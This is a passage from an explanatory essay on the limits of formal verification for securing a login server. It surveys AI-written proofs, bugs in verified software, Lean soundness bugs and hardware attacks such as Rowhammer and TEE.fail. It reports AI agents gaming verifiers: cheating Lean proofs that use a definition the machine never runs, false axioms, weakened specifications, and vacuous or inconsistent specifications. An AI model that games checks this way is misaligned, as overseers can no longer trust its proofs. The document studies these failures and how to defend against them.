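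Most tasks required a single function, and typical solutions were under 100 lines. One group of tasks involved arithmetic on very large numbers, which public-key cryptography depends on. Even with ten attempts per task, the models together solved only 48% of these in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Rust. In a sample of successes inspected by hand, about 9% had a specification that was too weak and another 15% had a poorly translated one, so some of the proofs established less than they seemed to.

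Progress was still fast. In an older test, models received a finished Dafny program and had to add only what the verifier needed to complete the proof. The best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, when all the models together reached 96%.

A login server consists of many modules that depend on one another. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on something closer to that. They translated 43 real software projects into Lean, including cryptographic protocols and distributed systems, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write all the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Newer models have come out since and would probably complete more.

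GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, which shows how much one missing proof matters. The unproved ones tended to depend on an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout a run and that several proofs need. The agents had to discover these invariants, and on the hardest projects they didn't. The projects are also small compared with an ssh server. GPT-5.5's median project had 65 lines of new code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof per line of code, so proofs are still long when AI writes them. The collection has few concurrent programs, although a login server handles many sessions at once and regreSSHion was a timing flaw.

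In five cases an agent made the proofs easier by replacing an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. This is reasonable, and the slowdown may not matter for a server with a handful of administrators. But if the specification doesn't cover timing or memory use, nothing requires an AI to keep the program efficient.

Ye and colleagues also had to guard against cheating. Lean allows a programmer to give a definition one piece of code for proofs and another for execution, so an agent could prove a theorem about a function that the computer never runs. The graders rejected added axioms and tricks of this kind, using fixed rules and another language model to find them. For 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished, the graders had rejected its work as cheating. The checker for proof-carrying code can still be small and simple, but it has to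 apply to the exact code that will run, in a language without such loopholes.

### Larger programs and the price of proofs

The older models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash proved only 38% of the theorems researchers tried from FSCQ, a verified file system. Newer work relies less on specialized proof tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole lemmas to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming assistant, and reports better results than systems built for theorem proving.

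In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger example. With little human guidance, Claude had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Zlib is real software that runs almost everywhere, but the theorem is easy to satisfy, because even a program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy it.

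*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates the cost of using AI to produce proofs on the scale of seL4. One existing agent costs $12.60 per problem on average, and the seL4 proof contains 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals, so the total would be about $0.9–1.8 million. The human proof took 20 person-years, which would cost $4 million at $200,000 per person-year. On these figures, AI would cost roughly a quarter to a half as much, and the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall.

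The estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, though. People had already found seL4's invariants and divided the proof into goals. In Ye and colleagues' tests, agents failed most often at those two tasks. An average price per problem is also of little use for judging goals that an agent can't prove, however much is spent.

### Can AI help with the specification?

Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what is safe, and that there was much less evidence of AI helping there. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, provide a fairly direct test of the part about specification. They used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8 under several conditions:

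| What the model had | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The request and the code | 85.0% |
| Also a verifier, with a specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The request, the code and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| Also a verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct specification clearly helped the model, and only part of the benefit came from showing it where to look. The model gained almost nothing from writing its own specification. Passing the tests was also a weak standard. The success rate of the unaided fixes fell from 85.0% to 58.2% when other AI systems searched for inputs on which those fixes behaved wrongly. Most of the fixes written from a correct formal specification came with a proof and survived this stricter check.

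Ma and colleagues then had AI auditors examine specifications that the model had written without seeing a fix, and 56% passed. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was that a specification described some of the affected functions correctly but left out the others. A specification that correctly states who may log in over ssh but leaves out the server's management chip has the same fault.

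So Dickson was largely right about where the difficulty lies, but there is now more evidence than when he wrote that AI can help with it in software. In this experiment, AI wrote the correct specifications too, after seeing the right fix and the tests, and put them through many rounds of checks. It was also good at describing what the surrounding, unchanged code does, a kind of modelling that avoided having to verify whole projects. The auditors found a false statement in at most 5% of these cases, though the figures are estimates because the auditors were language models. However, Dickson was thinking mostly of physics, biology and people, and Python functions are far easier to model because an AI can run them and see what they do.

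The abstract specification of seL4 has about 3,000 lines and took roughly four person-months, while the verification took 20 person-years. If the work for the login server divides similarly, most of it will be proof, where AI is becoming useful, and people could write the specification themselves, or at least check it for anything missing.

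## Faults found in verified software

A finished proof for the login server would still depend on a trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the proof to hold of the running system but that the proof itself does not cover. For the server it would include:

- the specification, along with the definitions of words such as "valid" and "session"
- the proof checker
- the compiler
- the runtime, a layer of support code that handles memory and files for the program
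- the unverified code around the verified part, such as the code that reads the settings file
- assumptions about everything else, for example that no other program edits the list of public keys

Jaeger and Hardin point out that an attack on a proven system can succeed only by violating one of the proof's assumptions, so a list like this also helps attackers. Researchers have found faults in all of these places.

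### Around the verified code

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each of these systems had a machine-checked proof that several servers would keep their data consistent. Eleven bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems of this kind.

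Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers each message once, but the surrounding code did nothing to ensure this, so duplicate messages could make the data inconsistent. In Verdi, a fault in the code that packs and unpacks messages let a client inject extra commands. The theorems were true in both cases, but the real systems did not meet their assumptions. One of the tool faults was worse because it meant there might be no theorem at all. IronFleet's build tool could report that a program had passed verification when the prover had crashed.

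Compilers show a similar pattern. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since any difference means that at least one compiler is wrong. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They also found bugs in CompCert, whose developers had proved its optimisations correct, but these were in the parts without proofs. After the developers fixed them, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which the team found no further cases of silently wrong code, despite using six years of processor time.

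One CompCert fault was in an assumption behind its proof. The model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The theorem was true of that model, but the compiler could produce instructions that do not exist on the real processor. The assembler rejected them, so the build failed and nobody got a faulty program.

A newer case involves a program and proof that AI wrote. For kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent spent a weekend attacking the Lean version of the compression library zlib. The blogger had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent launched 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs, and they ran for about 19 hours and 105 million attempts. They found no memory errors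 in the verified code, but they did find two faults outside it:

- The part that reads ZIP archives has no theorems, and it trusts the file sizes that an archive declares. A 156-byte archive that claims to contain several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.
- Lean's runtime adds 24 bytes to every request for a byte array. For the largest possible request, 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that into them.

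Neither fault contradicts the theorem that decompression reverses compression. The second is more serious because it affected every Lean program that allocates byte arrays. In a login server, attackers could potentially trigger an overflow like this before logging in, as they could with regreSSHion. Fuzzing found no faults in the verified code, which is encouraging but weaker evidence for the value of the proof than it might seem. The fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs.

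The way a model describes data can also contain a hidden assumption. Jaeger and Hardin describe a flaw in PKCS#11, a standard for devices that use cryptographic keys without revealing them. Some administrators keep their ssh keys on such devices. A device of this kind can decrypt messages, and it can also export one key encrypted under another. In a model that treats encrypted messages and encrypted keys as different types, one can prove that no sequence of calls reveals a sensitive key. But a real device treats both as bytes. An attacker can export key *K* encrypted under key *W*, then get *K* by asking the device to decrypt the result with *W* as if it were a message.

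### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries from the company Cryspen, which the paper calls "CE Labs". The libraries are libcrux, which is partly verified and used by OpenSSH, and hpke-rs. Nine of the vulnerabilities are in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and another let a counter that must never repeat return to zero, which can let an attacker forge messages. Two more were in the code that checks signatures made with ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme, and caused that code to depart from the official standard. A server that used ML-DSA for logins would depend on that code to decide which credentials are valid.

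Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied to the first of these reports in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan 2026). He acknowledges bugs in unverified components and writes that nobody had found any in the verified code. He describes a similar record for HACL\*, an older library he helped to build, which consists of 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. Users found bugs in those 1,800 lines more often than the developers found bugs in the specifications. But twice in nine years the specification was wrong, so the code was wrong even though it had been correctly proved to match the specification, and the developers had to change both the code and the proofs.

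Kobeissi's company answered on the day of Bhargavan's reply. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, the post-quantum method that OpenSSH takes from libcrux:

1. ML-KEM shrinks numbers by rounding them and later expands them again. The specification of the expansion step used the wrong rounding constant, so that in the one-bit case 0 became 832 instead of 0.
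2. The specification of encryption left out a conversion between two ways of representing the data, which would produce the wrong result for almost every input.
3. A lemma stated that numbers of up to 12 bits, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

In the first two cases only the specification was wrong, so the library still encrypted correctly. Trying to complete the proofs would have exposed the mistakes, because the code and the specification disagree and a sound checker would have rejected any proof that they match. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to write that completed proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition.

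According to Symbolic Software, the build files set the checker to accept the connecting proof without checking it. They also put the module with the false lemma on a list of slow modules that the build skipped by default, and no automated run ever turned on the full check. The project's documentation nevertheless listed that module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification of all the code before the team accepts it. If Symbolic Software's reading of the build files is correct, this was not true of these modules, and the checker never passed the false lemma that the project claimed to have verified.

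The fourth fault concerned ML-DSA. In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) reports that the specification of a multiplication instruction on Intel and AMD processors was wrong. The proofs took this specification as an axiom, so even if a checker verified every later step, the result would not apply to a real processor.

The proofs also depend on a tool called Hax, which translates the Rust code into F\*, the language of the proofs. An error in Hax could lead to a proof about a different program. Bhargavan includes Hax among the things that need careful review, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) discusses it after counting sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects.

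Both sides have a commercial interest. Symbolic Software offers cryptographic audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs, while Cryspen markets itself on verification. But anyone can check the arithmetic in the first and third faults by hand. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He thinks the two projects differ mainly in how well they document what they have proved and whether they run the proofs automatically.

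### False proofs that passed the checker

Lean's kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) is the part that checks finished proofs. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of "False", a statement that is never true, it will accept a proof of any statement.

Proof checkers accepted invalid proofs several times in 2026. The best-known case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account of how Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in July, produced with AI assistance, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported it. Kumar had exploited the bug deliberately.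 A comment under *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that he was promoting his company, which uses a proof checker that has itself been proved correct.

According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug also defeated comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted authors. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have the bug, but Kumar found an unrelated bug in nanoda and showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs.

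In September, Lean's developers fixed three more faults that allowed a proof of False (Lean 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them using the company's internal models. In one, the result of the kernel's equality check on two expressions could depend on its earlier comparisons. In another, nanoda also accepted the false proof. The third was in the runtime, so checking the kernel's logic line by line would not have revealed it. The runtime counts references to each object with a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a crafted proof could push the counter past its maximum, and the kernel would then keep using memory it had already released.

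The security company Trail of Bits found a function whose compiled code did not match its logical definition (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The function extracts part of a string. Under its logical definition, it should return an empty string when asked for one byte at an enormous position, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. Lean has an option that accepts the output of compiled code as evidence in a proof. Trail of Bits used this option to prove that the same string was both empty and not empty, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction in a few lines.

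The kernel was not at fault here, and listing the axioms behind the "proof" shows that it relies on the compiler. But a program can have the same mismatch without using that option. Its theorem would be true of the program's logical definition, while the machine would run different code.

The September kernel and runtime faults all require deliberately constructed input, and the Lean project notes that they matter only for proofs from untrusted sources. But every proof in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal comes from an untrusted source.

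### When the author is dishonest

A sound checker that the AI cannot alter, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, would reject every false proof. But if the specification permits too much, a dangerous program can still pass with a valid proof, like the login manager that leaks a password through the order of its account list. Cheating is easier if the program's author also writes the specification, or even just some of the definitions behind it.

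An inconsistent specification is the most useful kind to a cheat, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Jaeger and Hardin show how easy it is to introduce one by accident. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two messages with the same hash. A careless specification might instead say that no two messages have the same hash, which is provably false because there are more messages than hashes. If the specification for a login server included that statement as an axiom, an AI could give a valid proof that a server which admits everybody obeys the entry rule. Writing the program would not reveal the contradiction, because nobody has to implement an axiom.

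A vacuous specification is consistent but never applies. Jaeger and Hardin define a type of list with rules for adding a red or blue element to an existing list, but omit the empty list. No list of this type can be built, so every claim of the form "for all such lists" is provable. An AI could make the entry rule vacuous in the same way by adding the condition "if the configuration is well formed" and defining "well formed" so that no configuration qualifies. A person reading only the final theorem would probably not notice the problem.

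There is already some evidence that language models game verifiers. In AlphaVerus, presented by Pranjal Aggarwal, Bryan Parno and Sean Welleck in 2025, a model translates verified programs into Rust and learns from its own successes. The researchers had to filter out results that contained instructions for the verifier to assume something false, and specifications so weak that a trivial program could satisfy them. In Ye and colleagues' tests, people had set the specifications in advance, so the agents that cheated targeted the proof process instead.

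Weak specifications are also common without any sign of cheating. On Verina, a benchmark from 2025, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for about half of the small programming tasks. The much newer model in Ma and colleagues' experiment did little better. Neither result measures how often a model weakens a specification on purpose. This may not matter much for the login server, since an attacker can exploit a gap regardless of who introduced it or why.

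In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI will, within a year, produce a flawed Lean proof that passes comparator and that experts discuss for at least 48 hours before they discover the flaw. Max expects this to happen, mainly because AI companies reward models during training for proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards finding bugs in Lean. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools professionally, also expects models to cheat, but he thinks the Lean community would catch them sooner because exploits need unusual code and there are many ways to inspect a proof. He seems right about kernel exploits, but a subtly wrong specification would also count, and he admits that his analysis covers that possibility only briefly. Both want people to treat new definitions as suspiciously as mathematicians treat new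 axioms.

### Remedies

As a remedy, Tegmark and Omohundro rely most on small checkers, which leave less room for mistakes. The MetaMath checker is far easier to inspect than Lean's kernel, but the Python interpreter that runs it has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A fault in the software that runs a checker can be enough to make the checker unreliable, as Lean's reference counter showed.

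Running several checkers also helps. Lean (2026) names four kernels, written in three programming languages, and invites anyone to submit another. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, independently and at random, both would accept only one in a trillion. The actual protection is weaker, because an attacker looks for bad proofs that both will accept, as Kumar did, and checkers built to the same design can share a bug, as Lean's kernel and nanoda did.

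A stronger option is to verify the checker. Work is under way to verify lean4lean, a Lean kernel, with a proof written in Lean. This is circular, because a bug that lets Lean prove anything would also let it prove lean4lean correct. But an honest author is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, so the proof would still be good evidence, and people could check it with a different system. Even a perfect checker would accept a correct proof that software meets a bad specification.

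The specification needs its own tests. Expanding the number 0 would have exposed the ML-KEM rounding error. AlphaVerus has a second model try to write a trivial program that satisfies each specification, and discards the specification if the model succeeds. For the login server, testers could write versions that accept an empty signature, skip the check for one account or send the weights to a stranger, and confirm that the proof fails for each. This catches many faults in the specification, but only those that let through a kind of bad server that a person or an AI thought to write.

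Testing is also the main defence for the code around the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, which automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. Running every proof on every change takes more computer time, but it would have revealed the false lemma in libcrux.

A verified compiler such as CompCert, or a proof about the finished machine code like seL4's, removes most of the risk that the program changes after the proof. Secrecy needs additional proof, and Bhargavan acknowledges that Cryspen has none for the compiled version of libcrux. Barthe describes researchers' attempts to define compilation that preserves security. One popular definition requires programs that behave alike before compilation to behave alike afterwards, but a compiler can satisfy it and still fail to keep a secret. In 2020 researchers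 proved that a modified CompCert preserves the constant-time policy, though only for a model of what a processor reveals.

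## Physical assumptions and the hardware

The third premise is that the physical machine behaves like the model used in the proof. Even a complete proof about machine code applies to the machine running it only if this premise holds.

### Can a proof apply to a machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that program verification could not be a completely reliable way to guarantee what programs do, even in theory. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. But a program, in Fetzer's view, is a causal model of that structure. It makes things happen in a physical computer, and people learn how physical things behave by observing them.

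Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, which never aimed at an absolute guarantee. *Fetzer*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, gives a shorter refutation. Verification compares a program with a specification, and a specification that every program meets has a one-step proof, so verification is possible. This argument is correct but doesn't help much, because Fetzer was worried about the computer, not the comparison. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant behind the seL4 proofs, argues more usefully in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that people have to deal with every assumption behind a proof, but not necessarily by proving something.

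Tegmark and Omohundro want an absolute guarantee, so they can't give the same answer as the ten computer scientists. They compare the guarantees of provably compliant hardware to "immutable laws of physics". They answer an objection like Fetzer's by arguing that any physical system can be approximated as a classical or quantum computation. They want researchers to bound the error in that approximation and use those bounds to derive limits on the machine's behavior.

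Dickson objects that proofs apply to models of the world, and the models are rough. Engineers used a verification tool on the Perseverance rover's landing software, but this could not guarantee a safe landing, or even rule out a short circuit in the lander's computer. Around half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof. They would have to compare every transistor and wire with the design, and someone could alter the machine the next day.

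Both objections are sound, and they show that any proof about a real server is conditional, but not that the conditions are unlikely to hold. Engineers design computers to behave like symbol systems, which makes them easier to model than the atmosphere of Mars. The voltage in a circuit varies continuously, but the circuit treats everything above one threshold as 1 and everything below another as 0, so small disturbances disappear at each step. As a result, a processor can do billions of operations per second for months without a visible error.

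That record comes from ordinary use, but an attacker can look for unusual ways to use the hardware. Researchers have broken four assumptions that nearly every software proof relies on: that instructions reveal only their results, that memory keeps what was written to it, that nobody reads or alters data passing between the processor and its memory, and that the chip matches its design.

### Instructions reveal only their results

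A processor can carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. Instead of waiting, it predicts which way the program will go and works ahead, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Designers assumed that programs couldn't observe the discarded work. In January 2018, several groups of researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that let programs observe it.

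Suppose the login server checks that a position lies inside a table before reading from it. In a Spectre attack, the attacker sends valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then sends a position that points to a secret. The processor reads the secret before the check finishes and uses it to choose which piece of memory to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the piece of memory it loaded stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker can then time later reads to find out which piece was loaded, and so learn the secret. A proof that the program never reads outside the table is still correct, because the proof's model of the processor does not include this discarded read.

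In Meltdown, a simpler attack, many Intel processors began reading the operating system's protected memory before they had finished checking whether the program had permission, and the same cache trick revealed the contents. Proving the kernel correct could not prevent this, because the offending instruction ran in the attacker's program.

These attacks usually, but not always, require the attacker to run code on the machine. In 2018 a team at Graz University of Technology leaked about 15 bits per hour from a server by sending it network messages. At that rate, leaking a 32-byte private key would take about 17 hours. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take around 60 million years, so protecting the keys is more urgent.

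Makers of processors and operating systems have blocked the original attacks, with some loss of speed, but researchers keep finding variants. In September 2025 a group at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which the user of a rented virtual machine reads secrets from the software that runs it. It worked on every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to then and on some older Intel ones. Linux developers have since blocked it.

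Code that obeys the constant-time policy avoids many leaks, but the policy is only as good as its list of what a processor reveals, which is mostly branches and memory addresses. Two attacks used effects that are not on it:

- Some Apple processors inspect the data that a program loads. If a value looks like a memory address, the processor fetches whatever is at that address in advance. The GoFetch attack (2024) used this to extract keys from constant-time code.
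- Many processors lower their clock speed when they use too much power, and power use depends slightly on the data. Hertzbleed (2022) used this to make a secret affect the running time of code whose instructions never varied. The researchers recovered a SIKE key from a remote server, a few weeks before mathematicians broke SIKE altogether.

Hertzbleed is especially problematic for a proof because it lets an attacker measure a machine's power use with only a clock and a network connection. Engineers had long known that power use reveals secrets, but they had treated this as a risk only from attackers who could attach a probe to the machine.

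### Memory keeps what was written

Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times per second. Reading a row slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program reads the same rows hundreds of thousands of times between refreshes, it can flip some bits in neighbouring rows, even rows it has no permission to access. Researchers described this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014, and a team at Google used it to take full control of a computer the following year.

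An attack from 2016 resembles the login server example. An attacker rents a virtual machine on the same computer as the victim's and flips one bit in the victim's list of ssh keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, which nobody can factor in practice. Changing one bit gives a different number, which often has enough small factors for the attacker to factor it and calculate a matching private key. The attacker then logs in. The server has checked the signature properly, but against a key that nobody enrolled. In the model behind the entry and enrolment rules, the list can't change without an enrolment, so neither rule seems to have been broken.

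The Ed25519 keys described earlier resist this trick, because a damaged Ed25519 key is either invalid or just as hard to break as before, but the attacker can target other data. In 2023, researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute pointed out that OpenSSH recorded whether a password was correct in a variable where zero meant no and any other number meant yes, so flipping any one of its bits turns a no into a yes. OpenSSH's developers dispute that this is a flaw in OpenSSH, arguing that a program isn't responsible for weaknesses in the hardware. That division of responsibility is reasonable, but somebody still has to deal with the hardware weaknesses.

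In response, memory makers added circuits that detect hammering and refresh the threatened rows early. DDR5, the current standard for main memory, seemed to resist Rowhammer well. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how the protection in SK Hynix's DDR5 chips operates and found a few blind spots spread over many refresh intervals. Their attack tracks thousands of refreshes to exploit these blind spots. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that it worked on 15 memory modules and gave the attacker full control of a computer in less than two minutes. According to Notebookcheck, 73% of the modules were vulnerable to an attack on ssh logins that use RSA keys.

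GCVE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), the public record of the flaw, covers modules made from 2021 to 2024. Nobody can patch a memory chip that is already in a server. Refreshing the memory three times as often stops the attack but slows the computer by about 8%. DDR5 chips also correct some errors internally, but ETH Zurich researchers quoted in TechRadar's *New Phoenix RowHammer attack cracks open DDR5 memory defenses in minutes* say this doesn't stop Rowhammer.

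The memory on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, looked safer until recently. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first bit flips on an Nvidia GPU, but only eight, on an A6000 workstation card. It reports none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, a single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of an AI model from 80% to 0.1%.

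In 2026 several teams went from damaging data to taking over machines. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes a report on GeForge, an attack that produced 1,171 bit flips on a consumer graphics card and gave the attacker full control of the host computer. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes corrupting the tables that determine which GPU memory each program may use. It warns that an attacker can then corrupt data belonging to the GPU's driver, which runs on the main processor with high privileges. seL4's developers exclude this kind of attack by assuming that no device writes to memory it shouldn't.

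Nvidia had advised worried owners to turn on error correction, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The usual error-correcting code repairs one wrong bit in a block of data and detects two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, and the code then "repairs" the data to a wrong value. *GPUThor* (2026) reports 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks, including double and triple flips that error correction can't repair. The University of Toronto researchers used these flips to take control of workstations with error correction on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that there is no patch, and The Next Web says the researchers will publish their code on 15 November.

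All four GPUs in the GPUThor tests were workstation cards, and nobody seems to have published a similar attack on the memory in data-centre GPUs, where the largest models run. The lack of a published attack is limited evidence that this memory is resistant, because DDR5 and error-corrected GPUs both looked resistant until someone figured out how their protection worked.

Ordinary memory errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays, are rare and random, so an engineer can estimate their frequency and add enough error correction. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for a model that is wrong with probability ε at each step suits these errors. Rowhammer lets an attacker choose when and roughly where errors happen, which makes ε almost meaningless.

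The owner of the login server can avoid most of this by not letting anyone else run code on the machine, but even that may not protect it completely. In 2018 researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam flipped bits in a server's memory from another computer, using a fast type of network connection that reads and writes that memory directly. AI companies commonly connect their servers this way.

### Nobody sits between the processor and its memory

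Several manufacturers sell processors with enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. An enclave encrypts the memory of a program or virtual machine so that, in principle, even the computer's owner and operating system can't read it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. Attestation is the standard answer to Dickson's question about how anyone can tell that a machine is the one described in the proof. A remote user checks the signature and trusts the manufacturer to have put the signing key only in genuine processors.

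In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the newest enclaves from Intel and AMD. They placed a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket to record the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. The researchers could work out secrets inside the enclave, including the keys that sign attestations, by noticing when encrypted values repeated.

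An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine enclave. Nvidia's protected mode for GPUs relies on the processor's attestation, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers could run AI workloads outside any enclave while appearing to run them inside one. The owner of the server with the weights could therefore check the attestation and still send the decryption key for the weights to a thief.

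CyberInsider reports that the team spent less than $1,000 on equipment, some of it second-hand, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000 for spying on memory traffic. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. With both, the attack takes about three minutes. Two similar attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory.

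Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. Both regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products defend against. This adversary model is clear, and the example server started with the same one, in which the attacker can't open the case. But the model is of little use to customers who rent a machine and want protection from the people who run the data centre, and enclaves are often sold for that purpose.

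Intel's first enclaves used a stronger design. They added a counter to the encryption, so that the same data looked different each time it was encrypted, and they could detect whether someone had replaced the stored data. These protections took extra memory and time and worked only for small amounts of data, so Intel dropped them when it made enclaves large enough for whole servers. The choice was not physically necessary, and a customer with a terabyte of valuable weights might accept slower memory in exchange for the stronger protection.

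Tegmark and Omohundro mention Intel's original enclave technology, SGX, as an example of the secure hardware that companies were already building. CyberInsider lists SGX among the systems that the TEE.fail attack defeats. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack included in a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, extracted an AI model's weights by watching encrypted memory.

### The chip matches its design

Chip designers use formal verification more than most programmers do, because faulty chips are expensive to recall. Intel began funding academic research on verification after 1994, when a fault in the Pentium's division circuit led to such a recall. In a 2023 example, a computer took seven and a half hours to prove that a division circuit was correct. Whole chips are still too complex to verify this way, so designers also run huge numbers of simulated tests. Barthe lists several proofs about processors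 at the level of their instructions, including one for a certification by the US National Security Agency. Others concern CHERI, a design in which the processor itself enforces unforgeable capabilities like those in seL4.

All of these proofs are about a chip's design, which a factory then has to manufacture. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a "demonically clever" back door that a University of Michigan team built in 2016 to show what one dishonest factory employee could do. The team added a tiny capacitor, a component that stores charge, next to a wire whose voltage changes only when the processor carries out a rare operation. Each change adds a little charge, which soon leaks away. If a program performs the operation many times in quick succession, the charge builds up until it switches the processor into its most privileged mode, which gives the program full control of the computer.

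The back door is very hard to find by testing, because ordinary programs and tests almost never repeat the operation fast enough to trigger it. A proof about the digital design doesn't rule it out either, because the back door isn't in the design files and doesn't behave like a digital circuit until the last moment. The researchers had a working chip made, and the back door took up no more room than one of the chip's many thousands of logic gates.

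Nobody has publicly identified a back door like this in a commercial chip, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because such a back door would be designed to escape detection. People can look for one by comparing a chip with its design under an electron microscope. In 2023 a German team tried this on four chips containing 40 small hidden changes and found 37. All three it missed were in the most modern chip, which was already more than a decade behind the state of the art. The method also destroys the chip, so it can only show that a sample from the same batch as the chip in use is clean. These limits support Dickson's second objection more than any philosophical argument does.

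Owners can also alter processors after manufacture. Microcode, internal software that the maker can update, partly defines many processor instructions. In early 2025 Google researchers revealed that AMD had used an unsuitable method to check whether an update was genuine, which let anyone with full control of the operating system install their own microcode. As a demonstration, the researchers made the random-number instruction always return 4. A valid proof that a program creates its keys correctly from that instruction would not prevent every key from being worthless.

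### Contracts for what a processor may leak

One way to bring hardware into a proof is to write down exactly what a processor may reveal. Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for attacks such as Spectre. A contract assigns to each program *p* and starting memory *M* a list of observations, contract(*p*, *M*), such as every branch the program takes and every address it uses. Let hw(*p*, *M*) be what an attacker on the same machine can really observe. The processor satisfies the contract if:

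> ∀ *p*, *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>: if contract(*p*, *M*<sub>1</sub>) = contract(*p*, *M*<sub>2</sub>), then hw(*p*, *M*<sub>1</sub>) = hw(*p*, *M*<sub>2</sub>)

So if the contract doesn't distinguish two runs, the attacker can't either. The programmer has a separate task, which is to prove that the contract's observations don't depend on secrets:

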